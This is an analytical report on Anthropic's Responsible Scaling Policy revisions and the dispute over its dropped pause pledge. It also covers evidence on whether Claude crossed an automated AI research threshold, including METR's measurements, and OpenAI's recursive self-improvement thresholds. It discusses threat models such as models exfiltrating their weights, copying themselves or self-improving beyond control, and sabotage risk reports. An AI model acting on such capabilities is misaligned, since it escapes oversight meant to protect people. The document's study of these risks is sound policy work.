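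Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but came to support it on balance. They had never thought a pause likely, and they saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which Anthropic believed would leave it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could keep the promise and rely on the exception for competitors, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. The third option, which they preferred, was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks.

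They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted more scrutiny than publishing a worrying report. They also think Anthropic could have promised more unilaterally, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals. They argue that if the underlying problem is competition, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

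### The charge of a broken promise

Much of the anger in February was about trust. *TIME* reported that Anthropic was dropping "the central pledge of its flagship safety policy". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that the change was not a U-turn.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, gave the most direct evidence that people had relied on the pledge. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said the policy was binding on the company. They had contrasted it with vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Another commenter, aysja, wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause.

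Critics also recalled how Anthropic's staff had defended the original policy. When someone complained that it was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. In 2026 Hubinger said that he had been describing what the text said, and that Anthropic had always been able to change it. Habryka answered that a company has not committed to pausing if it can drop the commitment whenever it disagrees.

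Karnofsky defends the change on similar grounds. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and since 2023 he had expected such policies to work mainly by shaping regulation, with no need for a voluntary pause. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression of a firmer commitment, but rejects the idea that it could revise the policy at any time, because this revision took about a year. He guessed that there was "at least some truth" in the claim that people had relied on the promise, but was surprised to see so few specific examples.

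Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and he called this poor judgement that deserved criticism.

Anthropic can fairly say that it followed its own rules for amending the policy. The old exception for competitors is a weaker defence because, as Mowshowitz notes, it applied only if a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can cross the threshold first, unless it has clear evidence of a lead.

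The timing also counts against Anthropic. Thomas said that many employees could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change that February. But version 2.2, which Anthropic published in May 2025, still opened with the original public commitment. For the next nine months, outsiders relying on that commitment did not know that people inside the company were working to replace it.

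Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but wanted the company to answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to act on the old policy, but refused to call anything in the new one a commitment. On this view, fear of public anger had enforced the old policy, so Anthropic could not reasonably complain that people were angry. Mowshowitz promised to publicly admit being wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that significantly hurts the company.

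### Revisions from April to July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective April 2, rewrote the AI R&D threshold. Readers had noticed that the February wording could refer to either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic explained that it meant the pace of progress. The difference matters because researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily make AI improve twice as fast.

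Anthropic tightened the wording again in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8. Under that version, a determination of either of the following is enough to meet the threshold:

- **Replacement.** Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", and do so "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)".
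- **Acceleration.** There is "dramatic acceleration" in the pace of AI progress, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The acceleration condition requires that Anthropic "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It must also be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering" rather than to, for example, more staff or computing power. The trend must also seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration".

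As in earlier versions, doubling means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal yearly improvement of ninefold would become 81-fold.

The July revision made the acceleration test harder to meet. In April, Anthropic compared the pace of progress only with what it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research. In July, it added a second comparison, with the fastest pace it had observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. If progress would have slowed to half its former speed without AI, and AI restored it to its former speed, that doubling could have met the April test. It would not meet the July test, because progress would be no faster than before.

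Anthropic reasoned that progress in such a case might continue at the same speed, whereas the threshold should catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". That aim is coherent, but it means a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without triggering any of the duties attached to the threshold.

In April, Anthropic added to Appendix A that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" even in situations the appendix does not cover. Anthropic says it was always free to pause in such situations. The new sentence addresses some readers' belief that version 3.0 ruled out a unilateral pause, but it does not require Anthropic to pause.

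In late April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. A review can therefore now take place before a model crosses the AI R&D threshold.

Anthropic narrowed the rules on internal models. In February, risk reports had to cover any internal model that posed significantly greater risks than the public models in any of the policy's categories, including weapons. By version 3.4, they had to cover an internal model only if it posed greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier risk report. Anthropic also allowed each report to describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. It now has to share the fully unredacted version with at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance could read it. Anthropic said that it was growing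 and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely. This change leaves fewer people able to notice if a public report omits something important about a model in internal use.

None of these revisions restored a duty to slow down alone. In October, however, Anthropic took up the speed of AI research as a policy question in its Roadmap. The company plans to publish a framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and listed voluntary actions that Anthropic had taken towards them.

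## How Anthropic judged whether Claude had crossed the AI research threshold

From May 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic repeatedly found that Claude had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. In November 2026, it announced that Claude had crossed the threshold. During this period, the company changed both the threshold and the kind of evidence it used, so the findings are hard to compare.

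| Date | Models | Threshold in force | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Replaces an entry-level researcher (AI R&D-4) | Tests on research and software tasks | Not reached |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AI R&D-4, then two years of AI progress in one | Survey of 16 staff | Not reached, but harder to rule out |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Double the pace of AI progress | Staff productivity and capability trends | Not reached |
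| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Replaces all research staff, or double the pace of progress | Estimated acceleration of just under two | Not reached, with less confidence |
| November 2026 | Future models (Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were the newest) | Same as in August | Expected progress | Met |

### Claude Opus 4: ruling the threshold out by test

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it only had to show that the model could not pass the policy's checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks, because a model that fails those tasks cannot do a researcher's whole job.

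At that time, tests could still settle whether Claude had crossed the threshold. For example, Opus 4 did slightly worse on Anthropic's exercise in speeding up training code than a skilled person working for several hours. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a report for Anthropic on the models it had deployed by that summer. They could state without qualification that the company had not yet reached the threshold at which it would have to make an affirmative case about misalignment.

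A high score on these tests is much weaker evidence than a low one. The tests use short tasks with a clear measure of success, so a model can score very well and still be bad at choosing research questions or noticing that an experiment is flawed. Once the best models score near the maximum, the test is saturated and no longer shows whether a new model is better than the last.

By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview far outperformed skilled people on the training-code exercise. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Anthropic could no longer cite failed tests as evidence that its models were below the threshold.

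### Claude Opus 4.6: a survey of 16 staff

Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On February 10, 2026, it determined that Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4. But it added that ruling the threshold out now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", and from then on its findings depended mainly on judgement.

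As a precaution, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore did some of the work that crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required, without declaring that Claude had crossed it.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy, and its first risk report under the new one covered Opus 4.6 again. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was very low. With the tests saturated, Anthropic based this argument mainly on a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

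In its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The sample size alone is a serious limitation. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had answered "no" to a question, the result would be compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with about one in six of their colleagues answering "yes". A bigger sample would fix this, but it would still measure only what staff believe about the model.

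METR also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it, and that Anthropic's argument didn't account for this. The omission is odd because the new policy's threshold explicitly covered a dramatic acceleration.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what people had learned since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests had shown that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating any of those fields. That is reasonable evidence about a model that many people have used for months, but it was not available at launch, and a company cannot get it for a model that it uses only internally.

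### Claude Mythos Preview: claims about productivity

Anthropic made its next major judgment in April 2026, on Claude Mythos Preview. By then it had dropped the AI R&D-4 threshold and was asking whether AI had doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic concluded that it had not, although its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubted the staff's figure and considered a literal fourfold gain in productivity very unlikely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it explained that with such a gain, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI models and losing them in exchange for technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour. That work would include meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding.

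The disagreement may arise partly because people can measure productivity as either speed or value. METR (2026) explains the difference in its notes on a survey of AI use. Suppose a researcher uses Claude to make ten charts in an hour instead of a day. If the researcher would have made only one chart without AI, the other nine may add little value despite the time saved. METR thinks that measures of speed probably overstate value for this reason, although they can also miss valuable projects that AI makes possible. Value is closer to what matters for AI progress, but it is harder to estimate.

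Averages can also mislead. In one system card, Anthropic reported that its heaviest users estimated their own gains at a median of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. A gap like that usually means that a few people reported very large gains, which raised the mean.

The standard way to avoid relying on people's impressions is a randomised trial, in which researchers decide by chance which tasks a developer may do with AI. METR ran such a trial with models from early 2025 and found that AI slowed experienced developers down, though they thought it had sped them up. Later data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggested that newer models do help.

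But the trials were becoming harder to run. METR (2026) found that some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others could not say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that its central estimate of the effect was probably unreliable. If developers abandon the tasks that would take them longest without AI, a trial may understate how much AI helps.

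Anthropic also found that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity, not quality. Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an individual researcher achieves. The true gain in mid-2026 was therefore plausibly between twofold and eightfold.

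### Why a fourfold gain in output need not double the pace of progress

Even a real fourfold gain would not have shown that Mythos Preview met the threshold, because the pace of AI progress also depends on how much computing power a company has for testing ideas and training models.

Anthropic's policy uses a ninefold yearly gain in effective compute as its example of ordinary progress. The gain comes from using three times as much computing power for training and making algorithms three times as efficient. Doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year.

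Now assume that AI makes every researcher four times as productive, while computing power for both training and experiments grows as usual. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experimental computing power are about equally important for finding better algorithms. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour. Four times the labour gives twice the speed:

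- Algorithms become 3 × 3 = 9 times as efficient in a year, where they would normally become 3 times as efficient.
- Computing power for training still grows 3 times.
- Effective compute grows 9 × 3 = 27 times.

A 27-fold increase equals one and a half ordinary years of progress. AI has quadrupled each researcher's output, but the pace of progress has risen by only 50%.

To reach 81-fold, the company would need its algorithms to become 27 times as efficient in the year. This is three times the usual speed, so under the same assumptions it would need nine times as much labour. This figure depends heavily on labour's weight in the model. If the weight were two-thirds, about five times as much labour would be enough, but if it were one-third, the company would need 27 times as much.

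Cotra estimates more roughly that AI would initially have to multiply labour by about four to nine to double the pace. The required multiple then grows, because researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner. Cotra suggests it might be about ten by late 2026, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models. The two figures are close, but this is weak confirmation, because staff may overestimate their gains and Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain.

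The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview was therefore compatible with Anthropic's conclusion. A more direct approach is to plot the capabilities of successive models and see whether the line gets steeper. Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend, but it also appeared to belong to a new, larger class of models. Building a larger model can raise capabilities once without making later progress faster. Anthropic needed results from several more models to tell a single jump from a lasting acceleration.

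### August 2026: "not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic had another public model, Mythos 5, and an internal one it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described Model 2 as apparently more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic assessed both models in its August risk report under the July version of its policy.

Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its clearest tests had saturated, so they no longer registered improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic acknowledged being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

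The public report did not make clear how close the result was to the threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR read a private version in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

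METR rightly suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was a defensible summary of its best guess, but nobody could measure the pace of progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a reader of the public version could easily have assumed that the company was well below the threshold. Based on the private report and other internal data, METR judged it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed it.

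Anthropic's later estimates did not settle whether Claude had crossed the threshold. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company estimated the acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more in its September system card for Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model. Anthropic's chief executive was less cautious in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His statement did not contradict the formal finding, since progress can be drastically faster without being twice as fast, but it gave a very different impression.

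Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish the share of their AI research that AI performs. By this measure, Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's work in August. The measure helps track automation, but it doesn't translate directly into a pace of progress, for the same reason that a fourfold gain in output doesn't.

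### METR's measurement from inside Anthropic

METR made the most thorough outside attempt to measure the acceleration. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff worked at Anthropic with unusual access to the company's data. Their work was equivalent to about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the scores included those of unreleased models, although METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

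The main public evidence is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A reader of METR's graph put the recent rate at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15 (dprkay 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong).

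The confidence interval does not include all of the uncertainty. When METR varied its analytical choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

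METR also used evidence it could not publish. From all the evidence, it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Brinsa attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so it may not have been unanimous.

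METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but Anthropic researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon be able to.

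Readers cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted evidence might not have settled the question, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

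Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not predicted a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who had criticised Anthropic's security changes in 2025, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This makes it less likely that METR's result merely reflected its staff's expectations.

### Does METR's figure meet Anthropic's threshold?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded from the public version and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. The figure of 1.9 is slightly below two, but the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference means little. It matters more whether METR measured the same thing that Anthropic's policy uses to define the threshold.

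**The baselines differ.** One of the two baselines in Anthropic's policy is the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI was contributing significantly. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. That average cannot be higher than the fastest sustained pace within the period, so METR's baseline may be easier to double. METR also warned that the pace in that period might have been unusually slow. But Claude was already writing some of Anthropic's code in 2025. If this sped up progress before October, METR's baseline was too high and its estimate of the acceleration was too low.

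The policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole and illustrates progress with effective compute, whereas METR measured benchmark scores on well-specified tasks and was uncertain how well these reflect broader abilities. The opening summary of AP (2026) left out this uncertainty and described Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Gaining index points twice as fast would match the policy's definition of doubling only if each point represented the same proportional gain in effective compute. The benchmarks behind the index are also becoming saturated, which makes recent changes in the index harder to interpret.

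**METR's estimate of AI's contribution fits the policy well.** Under the policy, it only has to be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automation, so AI doesn't have to produce all of it. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, it adds about 0.7, so progress would be about 1.7 times the old rate without the other causes.

The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

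Some readers of METR's report doubted that AI had caused the speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread, that OpenAI's models had sped up in a similar way in 2024. Their rate of improvement roughly doubled when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trains to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents at the time, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

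Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. But it appeared in April, before most of the internal results that METR used.

METR agrees with nostalgebraist that causes other than AI helped start the acceleration, but they disagree about why progress has remained fast. METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted, so outsiders cannot judge which explanation is better.

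Commentators also disagree about the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but thinks the internal models rule this out. The LessWrong commenter dprkay agrees that there was more than a jump, and finds that the data fit quite well with a jump at Mythos and progress 1.63 times as fast from then on, which would be a considerable speedup but less than a doubling.

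METR's report therefore makes it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by October 2026, but does not establish it. Cotra's conclusion is firmer than the public evidence supports. Anthropic could judge this better because it had the evidence it had withheld from everyone else.

### November 2026: Anthropic finds that it has met the threshold

METR published its assessment on November 5. The same week, Cotra reports, Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, a day after releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models".

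Anthropic's judgment was a forecast, which the policy allows, so Anthropic did not have to find that Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 could replace its researchers, or that progress had already doubled. Outsiders cannot check such a forecast without the data behind it. Anthropic had shown forecasts for a future model to METR, but METR's public report omits them.

By relying on its expectations, Anthropic also avoided deciding whether any of its existing models had already crossed the threshold. If the July models had, which METR thought plausible, Anthropic's finding came almost four months late.

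## OpenAI's promise to halt at self-improving AI, and its rulings on its own models

OpenAI still has the kind of promise that Anthropic gave up in February 2026. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires it to "halt further development" if a model becomes capable of recursive self-improvement before OpenAI has specified the safeguards such a model needs. This requirement applies even if rivals have not slowed down, although another clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival is less careful. OpenAI has not rated any model as capable of recursive self-improvement, but in November 2026 it released the first model that it rated one level below that.

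### Model autonomy in the 2023 beta

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on December 18, 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI chose to track four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Model autonomy covered AI research along with a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and survive without human help. OpenAI planned to rate its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category.

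A model would reach High autonomy if it could do "open-ended, novel ML tasks on a production ML codebase" that amounted to a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a change to its own code that trains a new model to edit code better. The company expected such a model to speed up research immediately, but not yet to keep improving itself.

A model could reach Critical in any of three ways:

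- It could survive and copy itself outside the company, at a profit and with minimal instructions from people.
- It could get its own weights past OpenAI's existing security.
- It could "conduct AI research fully autonomously".

To illustrate the third, OpenAI described a model that, without help, finds and confirms a way to double compute efficiency, so that the same training needs half the computing power. This is modest progress. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient in a year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, a doubling takes between seven and eight months. OpenAI was concerned about the cycle that might follow, because a model that could do research alone "could set off an intelligence explosion".

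OpenAI would rate each model's risk before and after adding protections. It could deploy a model only if the risk with protections was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that risk was High or lower. If OpenAI forecast that a model would reach Critical, it promised to have protections ready by then that would lower the risk to High. Without them, it would stop work that made the model more capable, but could continue work on safety. It also wanted reliable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

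This rule suits weapons better than AI research. A company can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens and lose little. But in the beta's mock scorecard, protections against autonomy limited a model to single actions on explicit instruction. Such a model would be safe but useless as an automated researcher, so the company would have a strong reason to look for another way to lower the rating.

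OpenAI promised to test its models throughout training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. An internal Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could overrule the decision. OpenAI called a pause "the last resort (but potentially necessary)".

Mowshowitz welcomed the beta in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, but thought its Critical thresholds and its High threshold for autonomy were too high. When OpenAI rewrote the framework 16 months later, it set the Critical threshold for AI research even higher.

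### Self-improvement gets its own category

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, split model autonomy into self-improvement, self-replication and long-range autonomy. AI self-improvement became one of three Tracked Categories, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI moved the other two to a list of topics for further research, which have no thresholds. It said self-improvement posed a distinct risk, a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" whose consequences would be hard to predict.

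The new category has two thresholds:

- **High.** The model's effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with "those researchers' 2024 baseline".
- **Critical.** The model is "capable of recursively self improving ...". OpenAI recognises this by either of two signs. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model "causing a generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and doing so "sustainably for several months".

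A model that doubled compute efficiency by itself would have counted as Critical under the beta. It might not under version 2, because a model could make one such discovery without being a superhuman researcher or sustaining progress at five times the old speed for months.

Version 2 also weakened the High level. Under the beta, OpenAI could not deploy a High model until protections reduced the risk to Medium. Version 2 still generally requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before a High model is deployed, but its only specific requirement for self-improvement at that level is a set of security controls. For cyberattacks, it also requires protection against misalignment before OpenAI uses a High model widely inside the company. The lack of this requirement for self-improvement is odd, because self-improvement is mainly an internal risk. OpenAI partly covers the gap elsewhere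 in the framework by listing a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response for High models in any category.

Version 2 also ties testing more closely to deployment. OpenAI tests every frontier model that it plans to release, and any agent that substantially extends the frontier, even if it is only used internally. It will test a model during development if it forecasts that severe harm could occur before release. The beta called for testing after each doubling of compute, which left less to the company's judgement.

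### What OpenAI would have to halt, and for how long

At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to halt until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". On its own, this promise would let the company resume as soon as it had written the standard down. But the general rule for Critical models also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI must write a standard and then meet it. OpenAI would write the standard itself, and its leadership would decide whether the safeguards were good enough, with a board committee overseeing the decision.

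The promise to halt was partly a placeholder. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level. The promise would therefore fully apply only if a model became Critical sooner than OpenAI expected, or if the company was slow to finish the update.

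The table of thresholds also leaves open what "further development" covers. It could mean the one model that crossed the threshold, every model at least as capable, or all of the company's frontier work. The beta's rule applied to the individual model. That scope makes sense for weapons, but for self-improvement it would leave most of the danger unaddressed, because OpenAI could stop training the Critical model and still use it to design a successor.

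The one precedent concerns Critical cyber capabilities, for which Version 2 makes the same promise. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out such capabilities in Astra. It paused some of its training while it strengthened its safeguards, and released the model on September 3. OpenAI evidently treats the rule as allowing work to continue under safeguards it considers adequate, and would probably read the promise about self-improvement the same way.

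### The clause about rivals

In a short section on "marginal risk", OpenAI considers what it would do if another developer built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The danger to the world would then be higher whatever OpenAI did, and its own safeguards could achieve less. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

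- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The clause is narrower than the one in Anthropic's old policy, which applied even if a rival was only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI has to confirm that the rival has already crossed it. The third condition provides less protection than it seems to, because if the rival had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be more protective. The main limit is therefore the first condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether that is met.

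The reasoning behind the clause also applies poorly to self-improvement. Once one public model will help anybody make a particular weapon, a second model that does the same may add little danger. But a second company with self-improving AI adds another process that could escape control, and puts more pressure on the first company to hurry. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to argue honestly that developing self-improving AI too did not meaningfully increase the risk. It would also struggle to confirm what a rival was doing, because a company can automate its research without releasing anything.

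It is unclear whether the clause lets OpenAI lift a halt. It allows OpenAI to change "the level of safeguards that we require", which may not cover a halt. But OpenAI lists the halt among its safeguard guidelines, and it could also end a halt by setting a Critical standard that is easier to meet.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI does not require itself to acknowledge this publicly.

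### How much progress the lagging indicator lets through

As an example of the Critical pace, OpenAI gives one generation of improvement in four weeks, and its example of a generation is the jump from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models. Four weeks is a fifth of the 2024 time, so the same jump would have taken 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI does not say how long "several months" is, so this report assumes six.

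Six months is 26 weeks, enough for six and a half generations at four weeks each. At the 2024 pace, those generations would have taken 130 weeks, or two and a half years. Since half a year of that progress would have happened anyway, the company would be two years ahead of the 2024 pace by the time the indicator registered.

This assumes that progress jumps from the old speed to five times that speed overnight. A gradual rise would allow more progress. If the pace climbed steadily from one to five times the 2024 speed over a year, it would average three times that speed, so the year would add three years' worth of progress at the 2024 speed before the count of "several months" began.

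| Path to the lagging indicator | Equivalent time at the 2024 pace | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Three months at five times the pace | 1¼ years | About 3 |
| Six months at five times the pace | 2½ years | 6½ |
| A year's steady climb to five times the pace, then six months there | 5½ years | About 14 |

Progress might also keep accelerating beyond five times the old pace, which would make each of these figures larger.

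A fivefold pace is far harder to reach than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. In the simple model that Cotra uses, doubling the pace takes nine times the usual research labour. A fivefold pace would fit five years of growth, at ninefold a year, into one year, for a total of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become about 19,700 times (3⁹) as efficient. That is nine years of the usual threefold gains in one year, which in this model takes 9², or 81, times the usual labour.

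The figure of 81 is at least as uncertain as that of nine, but it shows that a company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far from OpenAI's lagging indicator.

### The criticism of May 2026

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, also argues that the threshold comes too late, and estimates that about three years of progress could accumulate by then. It objects that OpenAI judges its own models and that nobody can measure the threshold. OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement", explained how to compare generations, or specified how long "several months" is.

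The complaint about measurement is the most damaging, partly because OpenAI's own rules make a capability a Tracked Category only if the company can build tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. To measure the lagging indicator, OpenAI would need to know how much better one model is than another, how long an equal improvement took in 2024, and how much of the speedup the model caused. METR struggled with similar problems at Anthropic, even though it had far more data than the public has.

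The post contrasts OpenAI's fivefold threshold with Anthropic's twofold one. OpenAI's threshold does come later, but the two use different baselines, and OpenAI's triggers a much stronger response.

The post proposes halting when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, has passed two months. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. This threshold is numerical, and a halt would not have to wait for months of runaway progress. But METR's present tasks could not measure it, because they neared their limit at 16 hours and two working months is about 330 hours, some 20 times as long. METR would need a new set of very long tasks, and success on them would still not show how fast a whole company's research was moving.

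The best reply on OpenAI's behalf is that either indicator is enough, so it does not have to wait for the lagging one. A superhuman research agent would count as Critical from the day OpenAI recognised it. If a fivefold pace takes about 81 times the usual labour, a company would quite possibly have such an agent before it reached that pace.

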